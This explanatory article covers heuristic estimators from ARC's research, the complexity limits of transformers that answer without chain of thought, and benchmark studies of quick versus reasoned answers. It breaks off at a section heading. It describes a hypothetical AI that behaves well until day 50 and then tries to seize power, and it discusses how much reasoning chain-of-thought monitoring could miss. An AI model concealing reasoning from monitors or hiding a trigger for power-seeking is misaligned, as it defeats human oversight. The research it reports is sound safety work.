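# Heuristic Arguments, Complexity Theory and the Gap Between an AI Model's Quick Estimates and Its Full Computation

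## What is the difference between a quick estimate and a full computation?

In mathematics and computer science, a heuristic argument gives reasons for an estimate of some quantity without proving it, and further arguments can change the estimate. People use such arguments when the exact value would take too long to compute or when nobody knows how to prove it. For example, a physicist can estimate how fast a room cools through an open window without following each molecule of air. Neural networks also call for such estimates, because their outputs result from billions of arithmetic steps that no person can trace. A quick estimate of a computation's output may differ from the actual output. Some AI safety researchers now study how these errors arise and whether they follow a predictable pattern.

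### Counting twin primes

The standard example is counting twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A full computation checks every x up to N and counts the pairs (x, x + 2) in which both numbers are prime. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes a much faster way to estimate the count, taken from the mathematician Terence Tao.

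By the prime number theorem, a random whole number x up to N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The same is true of x + 2. It is extremely hard to work out how often both are prime. The presumption of independence is the default rule for such cases, and it treats two quantities as unrelated until an argument shows a relation. Under that rule, the two probabilities multiply to 1/(ln N)², so N candidates should yield about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 2.

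The two events are related, and the estimate is off by a constant factor. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, and an odd number is twice as likely to be prime as a random number. That doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3 lowers it. If x and x + 2 were independent, the chance that neither is divisible by 3 would be (2/3)² = 4/9. But this happens only when x leaves remainder 2 on division by 3, which has a chance of 1/3, so the estimate must also be multiplied by 3/4. The same reasoning gives a factor of 15/16 for the prime 5, 35/36 for 7, and p(p − 2)/(p − 1)² for any odd prime p. The product of these factors goes from 2 to 1.5, 1.41 and 1.37, and settles at about 1.32, so all the known corrections together raise the first estimate by about 30%.

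Between 10,000 and 10,100, the uncorrected formula predicts about 1.2 pairs and the corrected one about 1.6. Checking every number finds four pairs, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. If pairs fell at random at the corrected rate, a range this long would contain four or more about 7% of the time, so the difference doesn't indicate a flaw in the argument.

Christiano and colleagues attribute that kind of miss to chance and distinguish it from something more serious, which they call defeasibility. For pairs (x, x + 1), the same recipe gives N/(ln N)² pairs and a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair in which both are prime. The probability of 1 accounted for chance but not for the possibility that someone would notice parity.

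Some relations are harder to notice than parity. The same style of argument predicts that a³ + b³ = c³ has infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, thinly spread, with about three among numbers up to a million. A search that far finds none, an outcome with a probability of about 5% under the estimate. The estimate does not account for an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. Every large solution must arise from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability that a solution exists drops from 1 to 0. Such reversals seem to be rare. Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions, while the naive estimate predicts infinitely many very sparse ones. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988, and in the smallest counterexample d is 422,481.

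An estimate takes much less work than a proof, because a proof has to rule out every relation that nobody has noticed yet. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and guessed that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of them, though they warn against taking the figure too seriously. For twin primes, the estimate takes a few lines, but nobody has yet proved that there are infinitely many pairs, even after a year in which AI systems settled many famous problems. Mathematicians have proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other. Han (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186*, a Chinese-language interview with the statistician Weijie Su, traces that distance from 70 million in 2013 to 246 in 2014 and then to 186, which Su reached in 2026 with an internal version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Prime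 gaps at most 182* (2026), a manuscript that GPT-6 Astra wrote at Romyar Sharifi's prompting, goes slightly lower. Su still considers a proof of the twin prime conjecture far off, because the methods behind these records run into a structural obstacle that finer calculation cannot remove.

### Two gaps

With AI models, the contrast between estimate and computation appears in two places.

A language model, which is a neural network that produces text, can produce both a quick estimate and a long computation. It gives the estimate when it answers a question immediately, and it does the long computation when it first writes out intermediate text, called a chain of thought. The two answers may disagree, and experimenters can measure how often by asking a model the same questions with and without a chain of thought.

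The other gap arises when someone outside the model wants to know how it behaves across far more inputs than they can run it on. An algorithm might instead estimate the behaviour from the model's internal structure. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano, Neyman and Xu wrote their paper, has built its research programme around this idea. It looks for "heuristic explanations" of a model's behaviour and hopes to use them to estimate the probability of rare failures and to detect when a model produces a familiar output by an unfamiliar mechanism.

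Christiano and colleagues present formal heuristic arguments as a third option alongside interpretability research and formal verification. Interpretability researchers try to help people understand what a network is doing, but some networks may work in ways people can't understand. Formal verification requires a proof, and even simple properties of small networks may have none. A machine could check a formal heuristic argument, as it can a proof, but the argument would remain uncertain and open to revision, like a human interpretation.

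Their proposal concerns the outside estimate. They write in a footnote that they mainly want to use heuristic arguments to reason about neural networks, and that they do not expect such arguments to capture how networks themselves reason. Applying the theory to a model's own quick answers therefore needs separate evidence. They give some support for doing so in the same footnote, where they grant that a network trained to predict the truth of mathematical statements might eventually learn to be a good heuristic estimator. But an immediate answer could just as well come from a memorised fact or from resemblance to a common question, and then it may involve no presumption of independence to correct.

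### Networks, circuits and hard problems

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function. The results, called activations, are the input to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed while the network runs.

Theorists often work with a simpler object, the Boolean circuit, which takes input bits, each 0 or 1, and passes them through gates such as AND, OR and XOR until a final gate gives the output. Christiano and colleagues propose testing estimators on the problem of estimating the fraction of inputs on which a given circuit outputs 1. This fraction is an average over inputs, and the analogous quantity for a network might be the fraction of prompts that lead to some harmful action. Independence can fail here just as it does for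 consecutive primes. For example, if an AND gate receives a bit z and its opposite, NOT z, each has a 1/2 chance of being 1, so the presumption of independence gives 1/4, while the true answer is 0.

For a circuit with n input bits, the full computation takes 2ⁿ runs, which quickly becomes impossible as n grows. For example, SHA-256, a hash function widely used in computer security, turns its input into 256 scrambled bits. Nobody could do the 2²⁵⁶ runs needed to check whether any 256-bit input produces all zeros. But if every output bit behaves like an independent coin flip, the chance that at least one input does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

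The usual way around this is sampling, which means running the computation on random inputs and averaging the results. Its accuracy depends on the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Averaging k independent samples divides the variance by k, so the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Sampling works well for common events but badly for rare ones, since distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² takes about 2²⁵⁶ samples. An argument from the structure of the circuit can sometimes distinguish them in a few steps.

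Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and theorists treat this as the rough limit of what is feasible. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a polynomial-time program can check. For example, "Does some input make this circuit output 1?" is in NP because such an input serves as the certificate. coNP is the class of questions for which every "no" has such a certificate. "Does this circuit output 0 on every input?" is in coNP because a single counterexample shows that the answer is no. Claims that a system never does a certain thing tend to have this form, and nobody knows whether the true ones always have short proofs.

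The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 2026) still listed it as unsolved on 28 November 2026. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP. Complexity theorists have regarded that analogue as a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

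Whether P equals NP matters for pseudorandomness. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a much longer string by a fixed rule. The long string is far from random, since there are only as many possible strings as seeds, but it should look random to any observer with limited computing power. A distinguisher is a test such an observer might use to tell a structured object from a random one, or an estimate from the truth. If P equalled NP, a polynomial-time distinguisher could defeat every generator of this kind, because checking a guessed seed is easy and so finding one would be easy too. Encryption has the same weakness, which is why *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) lists bank transactions and nuclear secrets among the things at risk from an AI solution. The risk comes from a practical algorithm showing that P equals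 NP, not from a proof that they differ. Theorems about errors that no efficient test can detect therefore usually assume that certain problems are hard, which has not yet been proved.

### Why the form of the error matters

When many estimates are combined, their random errors largely cancel, but a bias they all share does not. Suppose that 10,000 separate estimates are each off by 1, up or down at random. Their sum will typically be off by about 100, and their average by about 0.01. If each estimate is instead 0.1 too high, the average is also 0.1 too high. That is ten times the previous error in the average, even though each individual error is ten times smaller.

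Prime counts come close to the benign case. Adding up 1/ln x for every x from 2 to a million predicts about 78,630 primes, and there are 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error in such an estimate for the primes up to N grows little faster than the square root of N, roughly as it would if coin flips had decided which numbers are prime. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026. The error still has a pattern, because the sum overshoots at every N that anyone has checked, although J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the sign must eventually change.

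An error can also be predictable even if it averages out to zero. For example, an estimate might be 1 too high on every even input and 1 too low on every odd one. Anyone who notices the pattern can correct the estimate, and anyone who can choose the inputs can exploit the error. Such an error is systematic, meaning that someone with the right test or information could predict it from the input.

In a 2023 interview with Mark Xu, Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, described a version with higher stakes, in which an AI system checks the date each day, behaves well until day 50 and then tries to seize power. Xu supposed that training covers only the first 40 days. An estimate based on the system's training record would then be right about all 40 days but wrong about day 50, and more samples from the same period would not help. Xu hoped that an argument from structure would do better,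 because any explanation of the good behaviour has to include the fact that the date check always gave the same result during training. When the result changes on day 50, that explanation no longer applies, and a monitor could raise an alarm before anyone knows what the system is about to do. Filan was not fully convinced, because honest systems also meet situations that were absent from training.

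The choice of arguments can bias an estimate even when each argument is correct. Christiano and colleagues consider sums of many terms, each +1 or −1, with no reason to expect either sign. With 10,000 terms, the default estimate is 0, and the true sum will usually be within a couple of hundred of it. Someone who computes the terms but reports only the positive ones, about 5,000 of them, can push the estimate to 5,000 without saying anything false. Valid proofs cannot mislead in this way, because they bring the reader closer to the truth whoever supplies them. ARC therefore counts cherry-picking among its open subproblems. An automated search for explanations must not favour those that push the estimate in one direction.

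## How do a language model's quick answers differ from its reasoned ones?

A language model writes text in small units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks whose layers let each token draw on the tokens before it. The model runs through all its layers once to choose each token, a step called a forward pass. A one-word answer takes a pass or two, while a chain of thought of 5,000 tokens takes 5,000 passes, each of which can use the tokens produced by earlier ones.

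A language model has the same number of layers however long the question is. A model with 60 layers does 60 rounds of computation in a single pass, whether the question has ten words or ten thousand. Some problems seem to need more rounds as they get longer. A chain of thought provides them, because the model does another 60 rounds for each token it adds.

### One pass as a shallow circuit

A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates that a signal passes through on its way to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve at a depth that does not grow with the input. These circuits use AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates, with no limit on how many inputs a gate can read. A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, which lets a circuit count in one layer. Such circuits can, for example, sort a list and multiply long numbers.

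In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) start from their earlier proof that a transformer's forward pass falls within TC⁰. The main operation in a layer is a weighted average over earlier tokens. This requires adding many numbers, which MAJORITY gates can do at a fixed depth. The proof assumes that the network stores each number in about log n bits, just enough to count the n positions in the input. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that nearly all known results for transformers without a chain of thought place them inside TC⁰.

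Real hardware stores numbers in a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32, and rounds after every addition. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer with this restriction is weaker still. It falls within AC⁰, which is defined like TC⁰ but without MAJORITY gates. Complexity theorists proved long ago that AC⁰ circuits cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd or an even number of 1s. A transformer can do this if it writes down "odd" or "even" after each digit. The gap between immediate and reasoned answers is therefore proven at fixed precision, whereas at log n bits it depends on a conjecture.

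### Composing a long list of permutations

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and a list of instructions rearranges them. "Swap the first two" turns ABCDE into BACDE, and "move the last cup to the front" then gives EBACD. In the opposite order, the same two instructions give AEBCD. The result therefore depends on the order of the instructions as well as how often each one occurs. Working out where a dial ends up after a list of turns is easier, because only the total of the turns matters, and a circuit can find that total in one counting layer.

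With a chain of thought, the cup problem is simple because the model can write down the row after each instruction and work out each line from the one before. A parallel computer can solve it faster by combining neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. Eight instructions take three rounds of this, a thousand take ten and a million take twenty. The class NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to log n. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that composing permutations of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹. If circuits of fixed depth could compose lists of permutations of every length, they could solve every other problem in NC¹ too.

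Nearly all complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, and therefore that no such circuits exist, but *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) still listed the question as open in September 2026. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP that followed in November concern algebraic circuits and do not settle this question. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that long chains extend what a transformer can do also relies on an assumption, the weaker one that TC⁰ does not contain every problem solvable in polynomial time.

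If the conjecture holds, a transformer without a chain must fail on some long lists, though it could still succeed on most of them. Given a slightly stronger form of the conjecture, He and colleagues show that no shallow circuit does noticeably better than guessing on long random lists drawn from the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. Guessing is right one time in 60.

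Their argument builds on a 2013 result by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola. Given any list g₁, …, gₙ, they disguise it as a random one by choosing random permutations h₀, …, hₙ and replacing each gᵢ with hᵢ₋₁⁻¹gᵢhᵢ. The inner h's cancel, so the new list composes to h₀⁻¹(g₁…gₙ)hₙ. The new list is completely random, but anyone who knows h₀ and hₙ can recover the original answer. If some shallow circuit had even a small advantage on random lists, one could disguise a hard list many times, run the circuit on each version and combine the results to get the right answer. A slightly larger shallow circuit would then solve every list, which contradicts the conjecture.

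### What written steps add

How much a chain of thought helps depends on its length. Let t(n) be the number of tokens a model may write for an input of length n. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that if a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, solves a problem in t(n) steps, then some transformer solves it by writing t(n) tokens. They also prove that a Turing machine can simulate a transformer that writes t(n) tokens in roughly t(n)² + n² steps. If t(n) is polynomial, this number of steps is too, so transformers that write polynomially many tokens solve exactly the problems in P, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time.

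If it writes a number of tokens proportional to n, a transformer can imitate any machine that reads its input once and has a fixed number of states. Tracking the row of cups takes such a machine, with 120 states. A chain whose length grows only like log n adds very little, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem where it would help. Li and colleagues' intuitive explanation is that a wide circuit can try every possible short chain at once and keep the one that is consistent. Ten yes-or-no tokens, for example, have only 1,024 possible contents.

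In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each token records one step of the Turing machine, and the attention mechanism looks up what the machine last wrote at its current position. This requires idealised attention, a mask that hides the current token, and a slightly generalised normalisation step. The upper bounds hold without these changes. Merrill and Sabharwal also concede that a polynomial number of passes through a large model probably takes too much computation to be practical.

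Li and colleagues have the transformer simulate a circuit instead. Each token gives the value of one gate, so a circuit with T gates takes about T tokens. Once a value is written, later passes can read it as input, so its depth counts as zero. These transformers need only fixed precision, but each input length needs its own transformer, whose position encodings contain the circuit's wiring. Position encodings normally tell the network where each token is.

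### What trained models do

These theorems establish what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights, but not what training has taught a particular model or whether the text it wrote produced its answer. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) separates these questions and proposes testing the last one by comparing a model's direct answer with its answers after its own reasoning, correct reasoning from elsewhere, a slightly corrupted version, and irrelevant text of the same length. Boman reports no results yet.

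Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to compose permutations of five objects. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. Models that wrote out the running result solved the task. A control group was trained on the same running results but had to answer without writing them down. It did much worse, so the extra training information does not explain the difference.

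He and colleagues repeated the exercise with lists of up to 128 permutations. Models with a chain got every list right. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%). They also trained models without a chain, giving them the correct running result at every position. Models with two layers could follow a list for up to about 8 steps, those with four layers for about 30 and those with eight for about 110. Each doubling of the layers nearly quadrupled the number of steps.

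Some of the other results show limits of training. One task combines turns of a five-position dial with rotations of a tetrahedron. A shallow circuit can solve it perfectly, but the small models without a chain of thought got only a quarter of the long lists right. A model would get the same score if it worked out the part of the answer that counting reveals and guessed among the four remaining possibilities. Similarly, models that wrote down only some of the running results stayed at chance, although one pass can in principle combine several permutations.

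The same caution applies to larger models. He and colleagues described the 60-permutation problem in words to open-weight Qwen3 models. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, solved 62% of lists of four rotations when it could reason first, and no model solved more than 3% without a chain of thought. This gap comes from what the models have learned. A theorem about long inputs cannot explain a failure on four rotations, since there are only about 13 million such lists and a large enough shallow circuit could store every answer. Without a chain of thought, the models also failed on the dial-like version, which needs only addition.

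On ordinary maths problems, a model's last pass mostly copies an answer already in its written reasoning. Erasing this reasoning lowered the accuracy of the four models tested by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME, an American competition. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but shuffling the tokens lowered it as much as erasing the reasoning did. With only the first half of its reasoning on the AIME, Qwen3-32B scored 33%, and that half already contained the answer for 38% of the problems.

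This is good evidence that the written text supplies the answer. It is weaker evidence about how much serial computation the problems need, because nobody knows the best score a shallow circuit could reach on them. A model that has learned to reason before answering may also do unusually badly when it has to answer without reasoning.

### Plausible and implausible sentences

In "The cat that the dog chased meowed", a reader can work out who chased whom from the grammar or guess it from what dogs usually do. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, built a test of which method a model uses. It has 360 sentences with one to six nested clauses, and 9,720 questions about them. Half the sentences describe ordinary events. In the other half, an algorithm gives each noun a verb that suits another noun in the same sentence, so a mailman might seat a waiter.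 The nesting is the same in both halves, so a model that relied on grammar alone should do equally well on both.

The models had to give only a short answer, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. For DeepSeek, the two modes were separate models, V3 and R1. Easy questions are about who did what, and hard ones are about which events led to an action or followed from it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at level 6, the deepest nesting.

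| Model and question type | Immediate, plausible | Immediate, implausible | Reasoned, plausible | Reasoned, implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, easy | 80.9 | 43.0 | 94.6 | 91.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, hard | 18.0 | 15.6 | 58.8 | 60.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, easy | 54.6 | 32.7 | 79.1 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, hard | 7.2 | 6.2 | 32.7 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek, easy | 45.6 | 20.1 | 89.5 | 68.8 |
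| DeepSeek, hard | 18.8 | 16.8 | 51.4 | 34.3 |

Reasoning improved accuracy in every row. On hard questions, it raised Claude's accuracy from 18.0% to 58.8% for plausible sentences and from 15.6% to 60.8% for implausible ones. Plausibility made little difference to the immediate answers on these questions, because most were wrong either way. The shortcut appears in the easy questions, where Claude's immediate answers were 38 points less accurate on implausible sentences. With a single nested clause, the difference was 4 points. Claude seems to have relied more on plausibility as the grammar became harder to follow. Reasoning cut the difference at level 6 to 3 points.

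Models sometimes relied on the shortcut even when they reasoned. On hard questions, reasoning helped Gemini and DeepSeek more on plausible sentences than on implausible ones, opening gaps of 9 and 17 points where there had been almost none. In one implausible sentence, a bicycle orbits an ambulance and the ambulance cycles around a train. When asked what the bicycle did, Gemini wrongly answered "cycled around" after reasoning. This is a systematic error in the strict sense, because someone who knew only what bicycles usually do could have predicted it from the sentence.

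The design has some weaknesses. The implausible sentences contain clumsy verbs such as "took food orders from" and "blared the siren at", so odd wording may explain some of the difference. Madhusudan and colleagues acknowledge that swapping verbs also breaks up familiar word pairs, but they regard those pairs as part of what makes a sentence plausible. Some of the marking is debatable too. The answer key counts three entities in a sentence about a lawyer, a judge, a mayor and the lawyer's case, so the reasoning models lost the point for answering four. People in a small pilot showed no consistent effect of plausibility, but only three volunteers read each sentence.

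### Longer puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) increased the difficulty further in *The Illusion of Thinking* by giving models four puzzles that can be made larger step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. On small puzzles, standard models did as well as reasoning models or better. On medium ones, reasoning models did better, and on large ones the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point, reasoning models also began to write less, even though they were mostly far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Giving them the solution method did not help.

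The scoring makes a collapse likely even without a sudden change in a model's ability. A solution counts only if every move is legal and the last one reaches the goal, and a puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve 97% of five-disk puzzles, 77% of eight-disk puzzles and 2% of twelve-disk puzzles. With 15 disks, the shortest solution is 32,767 moves, which would exceed the token limit at three tokens a move. Another puzzle, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, so failures at that size are not evidence about a model's ability.

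These objections do not explain every result. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake earlier with twelve disks than with ten. It also failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves, though it solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles that take 31. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If so, this failure also reflects the model's training. The models date from early 2025 and have long been surpassed, so the puzzle sizes at which they collapsed are mainly of historical interest. Even the standard models in this study wrote out full lists of moves, which takes many passes, so the study compares more written reasoning with less and does not measure what a model can do in a single pass.

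### Answers without written reasoning in 2026

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures more directly what models can do without a chain of thought. It covers 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks in areas such as maths, coding and tool use. Prompts and output restrictions keep the models from writing any reasoning before they answer. The researchers express a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a person typically needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. They suggest that AI companies track this figure as a lower bound on how much reasoning a model could do that chain-of-thought monitoring would miss.

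Models before GPT-6 Astra had horizons of about two or three minutes, and the figure had been doubling roughly once a year. Early estimates for Astra are around 30 minutes. Astra also does much better on newly written questions, which exposure to the test problems during training would not explain. Without writing any reasoning, it can often answer questions that link four or five facts, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol managed two or three. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that the ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

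None of this conflicts with the theorems, which imply that any fixed transformer must fail on long enough serial problems but do not give the length at which a particular model fails. Better training or more layers can increase that length. Some newer designs run the same block of layers several times before producing a token. He and colleagues show that a fixed number of repetitions makes the circuit deeper, but it is still a shallow circuit.

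These studies measure how often quick and reasoned answers are right, and in the nested sentences they find one direction in which quick answers go wrong. None of them applies a heuristic estimator to the gap between quick and reasoned answers or calculates a model's errors from its weights. Prover-estimator debate, a proposed training method, addresses a related gap by testing a model's estimates against longer arguments.

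## How is a heuristic estimate of a computation made?

A heuristic estimator is an algorithm that takes a quantity Y and a set of arguments π about it, and returns a best estimate of Y, written G(Y | π) in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024). Christiano and colleagues compare it to a proof checker, a program that decides whether a purported proof of a statement is valid. A proof checker cannot establish a statement until someone supplies a valid proof, whereas an estimator returns a number even when it has no arguments, and revises that number as arguments arrive. Neither program searches for arguments, so people or other programs have to find them.

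ARC illustrates the idea with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any roots are calculated, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Each argument is a calculation of one digit. The sixth digit of √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and the sixth digit of √102 is 4, which lowers it back to 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

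In this example, each calculated digit changes only its own term, and the estimator draws no conclusion about the other digits. The same approach seems stranger when applied to a circuit. Suppose a circuit has 20 input bits, and so about a million possible inputs, and it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that someone tries. Sampling would suggest that it nearly always outputs 1. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Gabriel Wu, 2025) proposes a rule for this case that raises the estimated fraction of inputs giving 1 only from 0.5 to 0.50005, because nobody has yet given a reason why the others should behave like those 100. Christiano and colleagues grant that the samples are more convincing evidence about the value, but they want an estimator that needs an argument about the gates because such an argument would also help to explain the value.

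### Six properties

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have. Each must hold whatever other arguments the estimator has already received.

| Property | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | The estimate of a known constant is that constant. | There is nothing to guess. |
| Linearity | The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y. | Estimates of the parts should add up to the estimate of the whole. |
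| Respect for proofs | If someone can prove that X ≥ 0, some matching argument keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above. | Heuristic arguments should be able to do whatever proofs can. |
| Irrelevant arguments | An argument with no bearing on X leaves its estimate unchanged. | Only relevant information should count. |
| Repetition and order | Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing. | Neither adds information. |
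| Presumption of independence | If no argument relates X to Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates. | There is no reason to guess a positive relation over a negative one. |

Linearity rules out some sensible-looking methods, such as taking the midpoint between the best lower and upper bounds that anyone can prove. Let A and B be two bits so complicated that nobody can prove anything about their values. Exactly one of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so the four always add up to 1. The midpoint method estimates each at 1/2, for a total of 2. The presumption of independence estimates each at 1/4, which gives the correct total.

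The properties about irrelevant arguments and independence are still informal because both depend on what counts as a reason to think two quantities are related. ARC has since proposed also requiring that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors.

### A circuit that uses one input twice

A simple example is the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₁ AND x₃), where each input bit is a fair coin flip. The simplest way to estimate the probability that it outputs 1 is to treat the inputs to each gate as independent. Each AND gate then outputs 1 with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The OR gate outputs 0 only if both AND gates do, so the estimate is 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16.

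The true probability is 3/8, or 6/16, because the circuit outputs 1 when x₁ is 1 (probability 1/2) and at least one of x₂ and x₃ is 1 (probability 3/4). The estimate is too high by 1/16.

Call the outputs of the AND gates A and B. The output of the OR gate is A + B − AB, so its average is 1/4 + 1/4 minus the average of AB. The presumption of independence gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 for the average of AB. The true average is 1/8, because AB = x₁x₂x₁x₃ simplifies to x₁x₂x₃ (a bit multiplied by itself is unchanged), which is 1 only when all three inputs are 1. The difference between 1/8 and 1/16 equals the error in the estimate. It is the covariance of A and B, which measures how much they vary together, and it is nonzero only because both gates read x₁. This calculation requires no sampling. An argument π that includes the covariance corrects the estimate to 1/2 − (1/16 + 1/16) = 3/8.

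The circuit can also be written as x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃), which has the same output on every input. This version uses each input once, so the gate-by-gate method gives 3/8 immediately. The default estimate therefore depends on how the computation is written. Linearity and respect for proofs together imply that an estimator given a proof that two circuits always agree should give them equal estimates. The gate-by-gate method cannot do this because it does not accept arguments as input.

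Neglected relations can cause far larger errors when there are many of them. Wu's thesis estimates the number of completed Sudoku grids, in which every row, column and 3 × 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Treating all 27 of these constraints as independent gives about 0.00003 grids. Starting instead from grids whose boxes are correct, and treating the 18 rows and columns as independent, gives about 15,000. The true number is about 6.67 × 10²¹.

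The second estimate is far off because it presumes independence among three rows that run through the same three boxes. If the boxes and two of the rows are correct, the third row must be correct too, and the same goes for columns. One can count exactly how often three such rows are all correct, do the same for columns, and presume independence only between the rows and the columns. That gives 6.66 × 10²¹, which is within about 0.2% of the true value.

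### Means, covariances and cumulants

Neural networks calculate with real numbers, so the next step is to replace AND and OR with addition and multiplication. Christiano and colleagues treat each input as an independent draw from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. For example, a circuit might take one such input, z, and calculate z⁴ by multiplying by z three times. The true mean of z⁴ is 3.

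Mean propagation keeps only an estimated mean for each gate. At an addition gate it adds the means of the inputs, which introduces no error. At a multiplication gate it multiplies the means of the inputs. Since z has mean 0, the method gives 0 for z², z³ and z⁴.

Covariance propagation also tracks the variance of each gate and the covariance of each pair of gates. The mean of a product XY is exactly the product of the means plus the covariance of X and Y, so z² now gets its correct mean of 1. The covariance between XY and a third quantity Z depends on how all three vary together, which the method does not track. It instead treats them as jointly Gaussian, which gives Cov(XY, Z) = E[X]Cov(Y, Z) + E[Y]Cov(X, Z), where E is the mean. For z³, computed as z² times z, this gives a covariance with z of 1 instead of the correct 3, so the estimated mean of z⁴ is 1.

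The missing 2 is a third-order cumulant. Cumulants, written κ, extend the mean and covariance to larger groups of quantities. The first-order cumulant κ(X) is the mean of X, and the second-order cumulant κ(X, Y) is the covariance of X and Y. The partition formula defines the rest. To find the mean of a product, it takes every way of dividing the factors into groups, multiplies the cumulants of the groups, and adds up the results. For three factors there are five ways:

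E[XYZ] = κ(X, Y, Z) + κ(X, Y)κ(Z) + κ(X, Z)κ(Y) + κ(Y, Z)κ(X) + κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z)

The means and covariances determine every term on the right except the first, κ(X, Y, Z), which is the part of the three-way relation that no pair accounts for. If X is z² and both Y and Z are z, the left side is 3 and the lower-order terms add up to 1, so the cumulant is 2.

Three quantities can be related even when every pair of them is independent. For example, suppose two fair coin flips are each scored as +1 or −1, and the third quantity is their product. Knowing one of the three doesn't help predict either of the others, but the product of all three is always 1.

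For jointly Gaussian quantities, every cumulant above the second order is zero. Cumulant propagation generalises the Gaussian assumption by tracking cumulants up to some order K and setting the rest to zero. This extends the presumption of independence to larger groups of quantities by presuming no n-way relation until there is an argument for one. With K = 3, the method gives the correct mean of z⁴.

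Tracking every cumulant soon takes a lot of computation, because a circuit with 1,000 gates has about half a million pairs of gates and 166 million triples. Here an argument π can be a list of the cumulants worth tracking, and an estimator can combine two arguments by merging their lists. For the circuit that uses x₁ twice, a list with one pair of gates is enough.

### Through a layer of a network

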